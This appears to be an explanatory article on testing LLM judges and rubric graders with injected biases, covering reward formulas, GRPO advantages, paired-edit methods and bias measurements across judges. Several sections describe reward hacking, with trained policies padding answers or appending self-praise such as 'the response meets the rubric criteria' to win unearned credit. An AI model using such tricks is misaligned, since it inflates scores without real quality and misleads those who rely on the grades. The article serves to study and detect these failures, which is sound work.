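# Testing LLM Judges and Rubric Graders with Injected Biases

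## Rubric graders and how their biases become reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers, usually from other language models. Developers adopted such judges because older automatic measures check a text against a reference, and a question about someone's symptoms or a request for a short story has many good answers and no single reference. Developers have since begun using judges in training as well. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely, and a judge's score can serve as the reward. When the judge marks each answer against a written list of criteria, this is called rubric-based reinforcement learning, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers.

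Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. If a certain closing phrase earns extra points, a model trained on those scores can learn to use it. Such biases are hard to study in ordinary training runs because a judge may have many at once and nobody knows their size. Researchers therefore insert a bias they choose and measure its effect on either the score of an edited answer or the behaviour of a model trained on the scores.

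### From a verdict to a rubric score

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that outputs a score or a ranking. Its inputs are an instruction, one or more candidate answers, and the context of the judgment, such as the wording that surrounds the answers. Some judges are chat models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others are models fine-tuned to return only a number.

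A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one, and the order of the answers can sway its verdict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by showing each pair to their judges in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that scores a single answer has no order to affect the result, and its score can be used directly in training.

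Researchers have worried about the effect of answer order for nearly as long as they have used LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) credits Lianmin Zheng and colleagues with establishing the LLM judge as a scalable substitute for human preference, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues with documenting its sensitivity to position in 2023. The other familiar bias from that period is length bias, a preference for the longer answer regardless of quality.

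A rubric breaks the question of how good an answer is into smaller questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Mahmoud and colleagues use atomic rubrics. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The grader returns true or false for each criterion, with a short explanation. On a negative criterion, "true" means the fault is present and counts against the answer.

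Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward of Mahmoud and colleagues is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The first sum adds the weights of the good features that the grader found, the second adds the weights of the faults that it did not find, and the division keeps the result between 0 and 1. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly credits the second criterion because the answer claims to meet it, the reward rises to 1.0, and the total alone does not show that one of the three verdicts is wrong.

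*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) normalises differently. It adds up the weights of all criteria that hold, counting faults as negative, and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. Under that rule, the answer that scored 0.7 gets 5/8 = 0.625. An empty answer gets 0, whereas the other formula gives it 0.2 for avoiding the fault.

A rubric splits the grade into separate questions, so developers can see where an answer lost points, and each question is narrower than asking the judge for an overall grade. But a language model still answers every question, and the reward is calculated from its yes-or-no verdicts, so a bias in those verdicts carries over into the reward.

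### How the score trains the model

Many of these experiments train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues), and the grader scores each one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean from its score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, the sample standard deviation is about 0.16, and the advantages are roughly +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2.

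Only differences within the group count. A bias that lifts all four scores by 0.1 changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same 0.1. A bias that lifts just one of them can change a great deal. Suppose that four equally good answers all deserve 0.7 and that one of them ends with a phrase worth an extra 0.1. Its advantage is +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. A bonus of 0.01 would give practically the same figures, since dividing by the spread blows up any lone difference to the same size. In practice the answers to a prompt also differ in quality, and a small bonus then counts for little beside the larger spread. (The two ways of normalising a rubric make no difference here either: for a given prompt, one score is a stretched and shifted copy of the other.)

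In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) calculate the advantage an answer gets from fooling a judge that only accepts or rejects. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, their more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard maths problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems the same judges accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage falls to 0.7 or 0.8. Training therefore rewards fooling the judge most on problems where honest success is rare.

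The advantage also applies to the answer as a whole. It is a single number, assigned after the answer is complete, and it doesn't show which sentence earned the points. When an answer ranks high for its clear explanation, training also reinforces everything else in it, including a pleasantry at the end.

### Bias, error and noise

Zhou and colleagues say a judge is biased when its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays fixed. Many of their examples concern whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. A judge shows assertiveness bias if it prefers a wrong answer that opens with "Undoubtedly" to a plain correct one because of the confident tone. It shows authority bias if a citation of an imposing reference work changes its verdict.

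Judge error is a wrong verdict caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers this answer has made an arithmetic error rather than responded to style. They criticize earlier benchmarks for classifying such failures as bias. Rewriting the answer in a flat tone can help distinguish error from bias, because the verdict should change if it depended on tone but not if it depended on bad arithmetic.

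For training, the line between the two is less sharp. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Judge errors can be treated as either noise or bias. Random errors are noise, and they tend to average out over many answers. An error that recurs on a recognisable kind of answer works like a bias, because a policy can learn to exploit it. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues found graders that credit an answer for touching on a topic when the criterion asks for a precise claim, so a policy can learn to touch on topics to earn the credit.

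Some well-known biases are of no use to a policy, because it controls only the text of its own answer. Zhou and colleagues list twelve types of bias in four groups: surface features of the answer such as length or flattery, cues in the surrounding context, the layout of the comparison, and cues about gender or race. A policy can write a longer answer or sound more certain, but it cannot choose to have its answer shown first, and there is no order to exploit when a grader scores answers one at a time.

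Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation under which the expected bias term rises while expected true quality stalls or falls. For example, if average quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55 while the contribution of bias grows from 0.05 to 0.40, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.95, and anyone who watches only the score will think the run succeeded. The definition leaves out the mixed case, in which quality and bias both rise and part of the gain comes from bias. It also depends on true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore add a known bias, as a bonus to the score, in their training environment, CHERRL. The policy trains on a proxy reward that includes the bonus, and the score without it, the clean reward, serves as the reference for quality.

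### Why a sensitive judge may go unexploited

Sensitivity is how far the score moves when a single irrelevant feature changes. Researchers can measure it without any training by using a paired edit, which compares the scores from two versions of an answer, or of the grading prompt, that differ only in that feature. Measuring discoverability and exploitability requires a training run. Discoverability is how early the policy finds the bias. Researchers measure it by the onset, the step at which the proxy reward has separated from the clean reward and the behaviour that earns the bonus (the shortcut) has become common. Exploitability is how fast the shortcut and the proxy reward grow after that. The policy finds a bias without any insight when some sampled answers happen to contain the feature and score above the rest of their group, which makes the feature more frequent.

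Suppose that adding a closing line of self-praise, which claims that the answer has covered every point, raises the score by 0.2 on average. This is a serious flaw in the grader, but it doesn't affect training until the policy writes such a line, because GRPO compares only answers the policy has produced. If none of the 16 answers to a prompt ends in self-praise, the 0.2 doesn't affect any of their advantages.

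Lyu and colleagues report a close real counterpart. On about 90% of problems, one of their judges, a small maths model, accepted a bare assurance that the answer was correct and provable by theorems. Yet in three training runs of 300 steps against this judge, on hard problems, the policy never exploited that flaw or any of the 13 others they tracked. The reason seems to be that the policy almost never wrote such answers. Of 174,760 answers sampled from the base model, only 19 fell into any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, a run with 256 answers per step would produce about eight of them in 300 steps. Even if the judge accepted all eight, that is far fewer than the 234 to 804 rewarded answers that patterns in other runs had collected before they took over. When Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the policy by fine-tuning, and kept the judge and the problems the same, the policy exploited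 the judge in all three matching runs. This is a very clean demonstration, though it comes from a single policy of 1.5 billion parameters, integer-answer maths and a judge that checks against a reference answer instead of a rubric.

With rubric graders too, a policy can miss a bonus or find it late, even when the bonus is guaranteed. In two of the eight settings that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried, the policy never found the bonus. When the bonus was for self-praise, the policy began to exploit it only after more than 450 steps.

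Self-praise also arises when nobody has injected it. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the same judge to train two policies on science questions. Both policies had first learned from a stronger model that could see the rubric. The first had imitated the stronger model's finished answers, while the second had received word-by-word guidance on its own drafts. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases typical of self-praise flagged 75.2% of the answers in the first run and 1.7% in the second. One flagged answer was supposed to derive a probability distribution from physics. It described the derivation, included the claim that "the response meets the rubric criteria", and scored 1.000. When the judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the first run's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second run's fell from 0.894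 to 0.889. The judge had the same weakness in both runs, and it is less clear why only one policy exploited it heavily. Imitating answers written to satisfy a rubric may have made that policy more likely to mention rubrics from the start.

The choice of grader also matters. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains policies with different rubric graders and tests them on 541 instruction-following prompts. The policy trained with one grader explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions in 56 answers. The policy trained with another did so in only one, as did the base policy. Yet the policy that made 56 claims had become worse at following instructions, with its average test score falling from 77.0 before training to 73.8 after.

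## Building and scoring a pair that differs in one feature

In a paired edit, experimenters choose a feature that should not affect the score, edit an answer to add or remove that feature, check that the answer is still as good as before, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. Editing is harder than scoring because changing one feature tends to change others.

Choosing the feature takes some thought because what counts as irrelevant depends on the task. Warmth adds nothing to a proof but may be a large part of the purpose of a condolence letter. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, treats markdown formatting (headers, bullet points, bold type) as irrelevant, but acknowledges that headers and lists may help the reader of a technical answer. A rubric makes the choice easier. If no criterion mentions formatting, formatting shouldn't change any of the verdicts, and the experimenters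 can compare them criterion by criterion.

### Kinds of edit

The cleanest edit adds a fixed piece of text and leaves the answer unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such templates for four of its seven biases. Some put "GPT-4:" before an answer to suggest a capable author, or "GPT-2:" to suggest an outdated one. Others add a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, a claim of careful revision, or a remark about the author's social group. Zhou and colleagues also edit the prompt around the answers, placing the better answer first and inserting "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two so that the second looks like a correction of the first.

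A template can't make an answer sound confident throughout or lengthen it naturally, so researchers ask another language model to rewrite the answer. The rewrite can also change features it wasn't meant to change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where the question asks for the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), and the original answer reaches 11 in four short sentences. The rewriting model had instructions to lengthen the answer without going beyond its original scope. The longer version still reaches 11, but it is also chatty and includes a "ya know?" If a judge gives this version a lower score, researchers can't tell whether the length or the chatty tone caused the drop.

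For authority bias, Ye and colleagues have a model invent a book, with an author, year and page number, and cite it as a source for the answer. This edit changes hardly any of the wording, but it isn't entirely neutral, because a careful judge would have good reason to lower the score for citing a book that doesn't exist.

Simple rules can also do the editing. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) pads an answer by repeating some of its sentences, and truncates it by dropping a share of its sentences from the end. The original is assumed to always be the better version, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. That is plausible for most answers, though a short answer may well improve when it loses its last sentence. Verbatim repetition is also a crude kind of verbosity, and a judge that spots it may still be fooled by an answer that says the same thing twice in different words.

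We can compare the edits side by side using an invented example. The question is "Why does ice float on water?" and the answer is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. Freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice that takes up more room."

| Edit | Edited answer (invented) | Unwanted change to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Template: author | "GPT-4: Ice floats because it is less dense…" | None in the body of the answer |
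| Template: popularity | "…takes up more room. (92% of reviewers found this helpful.)" | None in the body of the answer |
| Rewrite: confident tone | "Undoubtedly, ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. Freezing always locks the molecules…" | "Always" is a stronger claim |
| Rewrite: markdown | "**Density:** ice is less dense than liquid water. **Cause:** freezing locks the molecules…" | The labels may make the answer clearer |
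| Added citation | "…takes up more room (Harlow, 2014, p. 45)." | The source is fictitious |
| Padding | "…takes up more room. Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." | The repetition is clumsy |
| Truncation | "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." | The explanation of the density is gone |
| Order swap | The original text, in second place instead of first | None |

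Truncation deliberately makes an answer worse and serves as a control for the length test. Soumik built 50 pairs in which a model expanded a short answer from 64 words to 178 on average without adding facts, and 25 pairs in which a program cut a thorough answer from about 485 words to 182. A judge that favours the longer text in both sets may be responding to length alone or to both length and completeness. If it favours the complete answer over the cut one but doesn't favour the expanded answer over the short one, length alone can't explain its verdicts.

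### Checking that quality has stayed the same

For each of 12 biases, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark JudgeBiasBench starts with 500 pairs of answers that people have already ranked, taken from the large HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Except in the set for length bias, the rejected answer can be at most twice as long as the preferred one, which keeps large differences in length from distorting the test.

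For the seven surface features, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) then rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the preferred answer and adding it to the rejected one. In the assertiveness set, for example, the worse answer gets the confident tone that the better one had. Setting the bias against quality makes the test demanding, but editing both answers at once makes it impossible to tell which edit changed the verdict. For gender and race, the edit is a short prefix on the preferred answer, such as "I am a woman."

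A rewrite can go wrong by making the worse answer actually better. Zhou and colleagues give an example from training data they built in a similar way. A user writes "I want to argue with you," and the preferred answer cheerfully accepts and asks for a topic. The rewriting model had to make the rejected answer look more attractive, and it produced a well-organised guide to arguing respectfully. This was more useful than the preferred answer, so the pair no longer tested for bias.

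To catch such cases in the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues have a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the edited pairs again. They keep a pair only if the model's verdict matches the original human ranking. This leaves between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs in each filtered set. The sets for answer order, majority opinion and the "wait, wait" cue keep all 500 because the answers don't change. Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs. They found the intended feature in 95% and an unchanged ranking in 97%. They checked 12 to 16 pairs for each bias. Flattery had the weakest result, with 13 of 16 rewrites having worked.

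So the surviving pairs look sound, but it is less clear what the filter removes, because the filter is also an LLM judge, Gemini. It removed 35% of the pairs in the gender set and 41% in the race set, and a prefix like "I am a woman" can hardly have made the better answer worse in that many cases. Gemini may have disagreed with the human ranking from the start, or it may have reacted to the prefix. If it reacted to the prefix, the filter discards the pairs on which the bias is strongest, and the benchmark will understate the bias. The filter also seems to leave easier pairs. Before any edit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the judges, agreed with the human ranking on 74% to 80% of pairs in the three unfiltered sets and on 79% to 95% in the nine filtered ones.

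Xu and colleagues work with single answers instead of ranked pairs, so they have no ranking to preserve. They take 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, collect answers from six models, and make a positive and a negative variant of each answer for each of seven biases. That gives 31,500 variants of each kind. The judge scores every version from 1 to 10. People checked the verbosity and sentiment edits, the two types in which a model rewrites the prose, and found that these edits preserved the answers' rated quality. They did not check the inserted citations, which arguably needed checking most.

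Making both variants also helps separate a judge's response to popular opinion from its response to any added note. Suppose a judge takes off half a point for any stray note attached to an answer. With only the positive variant, "92% of reviewers found this helpful" would lower the score, and the experimenters might conclude that the judge resists popular opinion. The negative variant would lower the score too, showing that the judge penalizes the note regardless of its content. A judge that follows popular opinion should raise the score for the positive variant and lower it for the negative one.

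Soumik asked whether people share the judge's preference for markdown. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, looked at 30 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. With so few verdicts, 57% is compatible with either no preference or a modest one. The judge's near-unanimous preference for markdown is therefore much stronger than these annotators' preference, but the check can't show that the right preference is exactly zero.

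### When style and position change together

In Soumik's first set of style pairs, the markdown version was always in slot A and the prose version in slot B, so a judge's preference for the first answer would have looked like a preference for markdown. Soumik later added a copy of all 50 pairs with the slots swapped and averaged the two results.

The average works because the effect of position changes sign and the effect of style doesn't. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that markdown is worth 0.5 to a judge and the first slot is worth 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that the judge always prefers the version in question. With markdown first, the measured preference for markdown is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. With markdown second, it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The average is 0.5, and half the difference between the two results gives back the 0.2 for position. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

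In this case the mistake probably did little harm. Soumik also showed the judges 50 pairs of identical answers, where any preference must come from position, and found scores of 0.04 or less. This doesn't settle the matter, because a judge may call a tie on identical answers and still lean towards one slot when two answers differ and the choice is close. On 400 ordinary pairs, Soumik ran the judges in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the number of ties from 12 to 54, so its verdicts did depend on order (or on chance) in a fair number of cases. Mirroring every pair makes it unnecessary to work out how much position affected the result.

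The length pairs had a similar problem. The expanded answer should always have been the longer one, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the model made it shorter than the original, so the longer text was in slot A in 34 pairs and in slot B in 16. If the analysis treats slot A as the long answer throughout, a judge that always picks the longer text scores (34 − 16)/50 = 0.36 instead of 1. Soumik corrected this by counting the words in each answer. In the corrected scores, three of the five judges prefer longer answers, but the paper's list of main claims still includes a preference for concise answers across all five.

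Randomly assigning responses to slots is an easy way to protect against this kind of error. It helped with Soumik's human annotators, where a third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, apparently without reading them. Because markdown's slot was random, those answers gave 14 votes to markdown and 16 to prose. If markdown had always come first, the volunteer would have been recorded as preferring it in all 30 pairs.

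### Rewriting the rewrite

Language models make unrequested corrections when they rewrite a text. A model asked to make a film review more negative, for example, will probably fix the spelling too, even if told to change nothing else. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the tone and the corrected spelling. To avoid this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites instead.

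Write $R(y)$ for the score of an answer $y$. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that has the feature to begin with, the obvious estimate of the feature's effect is

$$R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

The double-rewrite estimate is

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

Both versions in the second formula have been through the rewriting model, so both have the corrected spelling, and its effect cancels out.

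In one example, *RATE* measures how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which should not change. The original review starts with "It" and contains scrambled words such as "wsa" and "smoe". A reward model, which is a judge that returns only a number, scores it −7.6. The first rewrite starts with "Great", has normal spelling, and scores −5.6. The second rewrite starts with "It" again, keeps the normal spelling, and also scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is therefore −2.0 points (−7.6 + 5.6), while the double-rewrite estimate is 0 (−5.6 + 5.6).

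Reber and colleagues tested this on many reviews. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. As the typos increased, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores with and without the feature both fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This is a good way to test any measurement method because the right answer is known in advance.

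The two rewrites also provide a check on the rewriting model. The original and the second rewrite agree on the feature, so any difference between their scores must come from something else. In the example, the scores differ by two points, all because of spelling. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a large set of chat answers twice, changing the sentiment and then restoring it, the distribution of scores shifted visibly from the original.

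The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model is as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The second is that the unwanted changes and the feature contribute separately to the score, so good spelling adds the same amount to the score of a cheerful review as to that of a gloomy one. Spelling fits both assumptions well, but length fits the first badly. If a model lengthens an answer by adding an example and shortens it by deleting one, the unwanted change depends on the direction, and the double rewrite measures the combined effect of length and examples. Rewriting twice removes the general polish that a model applies to everything, but it can't separate two features that the model always changes together. Reber and colleagues also concede that the quality of a rewrite has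 no ground truth, and that someone has to read the rewrites and decide whether they are good enough.

The tester also has to choose which answers to start from, because removing a feature from answers that have it can have a different effect from adding it to answers that lack it. *RATE* estimates the two effects separately. For questions about training, the effect of adding the feature is arguably more relevant, because the worry is that a policy will start to add it. The extra rewriting is cheap, since two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60 with GPT-4o.

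JudgeBiasBench rewrites each answer only once. The same model rewrites both answers in a pair, so some of the polish it adds should cancel when they are compared. But the verdict before the edit is based on two unpolished answers, so the difference between the verdicts before and after the edit still includes any effect of the polishing.

### From two scores to one number

When a judge gives each answer a number, the natural measure is the mean signed score shift,

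$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{\text{edited}} - s_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The sign matters. If a padded answer gains 0.2 in half the cases and loses 0.2 in the other half, the mean is zero, and the judge has no general taste for padding even though every score moved. The individual shifts are still worth a look, because a judge could like padding in essays and dislike it in maths, and a policy can learn to pad only essays.

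A rubric grader's score shifts when its verdicts on individual criteria change, with each change weighted by its criterion. The mean signed shift is the measure closest to what matters in training, though the effect of a given shift there depends on the spread of scores within the GRPO group.

When a pairwise judge compares equally good answers, Soumik uses a signed bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature minus the share for the version without it. If a judge picks the markdown version in 30 of 50 pairs and the prose version in 10, and calls the other 10 ties, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. When one answer is better than the other, as in JudgeBiasBench, researchers count how often the edit changes the verdict.

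In an invented example, people have ranked the two answers in each of 200 pairs, and a tester pads the worse one. After padding, 46 of the judge's verdicts flip towards the padded answer and 14 flip away from it.

- The **flip rate** is the share of verdicts that changed in either direction, (46 + 14)/200 = 30%.
- The **net shift** is the difference between the two directions, (46 − 14)/200 = 16 percentage points.

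The flip rate measures how unstable the verdicts are, and the net shift measures how far the padding moved them in one direction. If the 60 flips had split 32 to 28, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the net shift would be only 2 points, which would be little evidence of bias.

McNemar's test puts a figure on that difference. If padding had no effect in either direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 60 flips should split about evenly. The test ignores the 140 verdicts that stayed the same and calculates

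$$\frac{(46-14)^2}{46+14} = \frac{1024}{60} \approx 17$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 17 or more less than once in 10,000. A nearly even split of 32 to 28 gives 0.27. Zhou and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 16 here and doesn't change the conclusion.

Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of initially correct verdicts that flip. Suppose the judge agreed with the human ranking on 160 of the 200 pairs before the padding. All 46 flips towards the padded answer must come from these 160, because the padded answer is the worse one, so the rate is 46/160, or about 29%. The 14 flips in the other direction come from the 40 pairs the judge had got wrong, so the rate leaves them out. This is meant to separate judge error from bias, since a preference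 for the worse answer both before and after padding doesn't show how the judge reacts to padding.

This measure has its own weakness, because it can't fall below zero. Any source of instability turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones and raises the rate, even if just as many wrong verdicts become correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the flips in both directions and a confidence interval for the rate. (For 46 out of 160, the 95% interval by their formula runs from 22% to 36%.) Without these extra figures, the 11.4% bias sensitivity rate of one of their reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, would look like a clear bias. Over 3,004 pairs, 288 verdicts went from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct, a net shift of 1.5 points, and McNemar's test doesn't quite reach the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

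Surprisingly many wrong verdicts became correct, even though the edits push judges toward wrong ones. The filter may partly explain this. It keeps only pairs on which a strong language model agreed with the human ranking after the edit, and other models are then more likely to agree too. If so, the filter makes the net shift look smaller than it would be on unfiltered pairs.

Flip counts also depend on how close the two answers are, because a verdict flips only if the edit moves the scores by more than the gap between them. If padding adds 0.3 points to the lower-scoring answer, it will flip pairs that are 0.2 points apart but not pairs that are a full point apart. The same judge with the same bias will therefore have a higher flip rate on closer pairs, which makes flip rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. Ye and colleagues suspect this is why their judges looked more biased on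 everyday preference data than on factual questions, where one answer was more clearly better. For judges that return numbers, Zhou and colleagues also track the average score gap between the better and the worse answer, which can shrink well before any verdict flips.

Scoring also needs a rule for ties. Soumik counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human label exactly, so a tie is wrong when people preferred one of the answers. KC leaves ties out when calculating accuracy. A judge that switches to ties after an edit therefore scores lower under Soumik's rule than under KC's.

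Finally, researchers can show each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same answer. KC reports this as order consistency, along with position bias, the better answer's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. A judge can have zero position bias by this measure and still be inconsistent. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the better answer in both orders for 60, whichever answer comes first for 20, and whichever comes second for 20. The better answer wins 80 times in either order, so the position bias is zero, but the consistency is only 60%. KC found a similar pattern in a small test of one 7-billion-parameter judge on Swahili answers, where the position bias was a modest −0.08 but only 48% of the verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

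### The noise floor

A verdict can also flip when nothing has changed. Most chat models generate text partly at random, so the same judge with the same prompt may prefer different answers on different runs. Without an estimate of how often this happens, we can't tell how much of a 30% flip rate is due to the feature that was changed.

Ye and colleagues ask the judge for a verdict on the unedited pair, then for two more, one on the edited pair and one on the unedited pair again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the unedited pair is repeated. The difference between the two rates is the part of the instability that repetition can't account for.

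Accounting for how often judges change their verdicts on repeated, unedited pairs can change their ranking. One test attaches the names of well-known models to the answers. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 13.2% of these cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 14.2%, which makes GPT-4o look slightly more robust. But on repeated, unedited pairs from the same dataset, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 7.5% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 14.4%. The names seem to have had some effect on GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict no more often with them than without them.

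The noise floor depends on the data as well as the judge. On factual questions, where one answer was clearly better, all six judges in that study repeated their verdicts at least 97% of the time. On everyday preference data, they did so 86% to 93% of the time. A noise floor measured on one set of pairs therefore can't be used for another.

In the invented example, suppose the experimenters judge the 200 unpadded pairs a second time and 24 verdicts flip, 12 in each direction. The floor for the flip rate is then 12%, compared with 30% with padding. The floor for the net shift is zero because the random flips cancel. The floor for the bias sensitivity rate is 7.5%, compared with 29% with padding, because 12 of the 160 correct verdicts became wrong without any edit. Subtracting the floor gives only a rough estimate of how much of a result is due to the padding, since chance and padding can both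 affect the same pair, but a result close to the floor is not evidence of bias.

For numerical scores, experimenters can score each version several times and compare the averages. Averaging also helps when a judge gives only whole numbers. An edit worth a third of a point on a 1-to-10 scale may leave a single score at 7 but move the average over many runs from 7.0 to 7.3.

Repetition reveals little about a reward model that simply calculates a number, since the same text gets practically the same score every time. The Skywork model above is of this type, so chance in the judge can't explain its 531 flips. But even with a noise floor close to zero, such a model's scores still move a little whenever someone rewords an answer. A better floor comes from a neutral rewrite, in which a model rephrases the answer without adding or removing the feature. If neutral rewrites flip 10% of the verdicts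 and confident rewrites flip 11%, we have learned very little about the effect of confidence.

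## What paired edits reveal about judges and rubric graders

A judge can fail a paired test by changing its score when nothing relevant has changed, or by keeping its score when something relevant has. Tests for length, style and position detect only the first failure, so a judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass them all. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing judges, therefore uses both edits that preserve an answer's meaning, which should not affect the score, and edits that alter the meaning, which should change the score.

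The large studies of general-purpose judges mostly measure unwanted changes in verdicts, but some of the more worrying results for rubric graders concern verdicts that stay the same when they should change.

### Length

Zhou and colleagues ran JudgeBiasBench on 18 judges. Eleven are generative judges, which write out a verdict. Seven of these are chat models with a judging prompt, and four are models fine-tuned for judging. The other seven judges are reward models, which score each answer alone. The researchers ran the generative judges on all 12 tests (4,504 pairs), but the reward models on only nine (3,004 pairs), because the other three tests need two answers side by side.

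The table shows nine of the judges. The first four columns of figures give the bias sensitivity rate, which is the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit. The last column gives the net shift towards wrong verdicts in percentage points.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | All biases | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
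| Auto-J-13B (fine-tuned) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 | 38.5 | 21.0 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (fine-tuned) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | – | 11.4 | 1.5 |

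GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest chat model here, reversed two thirds of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became the longer one. The newer chat models did so less often, but at very different rates, such as 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31% for o4-mini. Length was the worst of the 12 biases for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

Soumik tested five judges on the 50 pairs of short and expanded answers, and the results were more divided. A score of 1 means the judge always prefers the version with the feature, and −1 means it never does. The markdown columns come from a separate set of 50 pairs, each shown in both orders.

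| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, maths | Markdown, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

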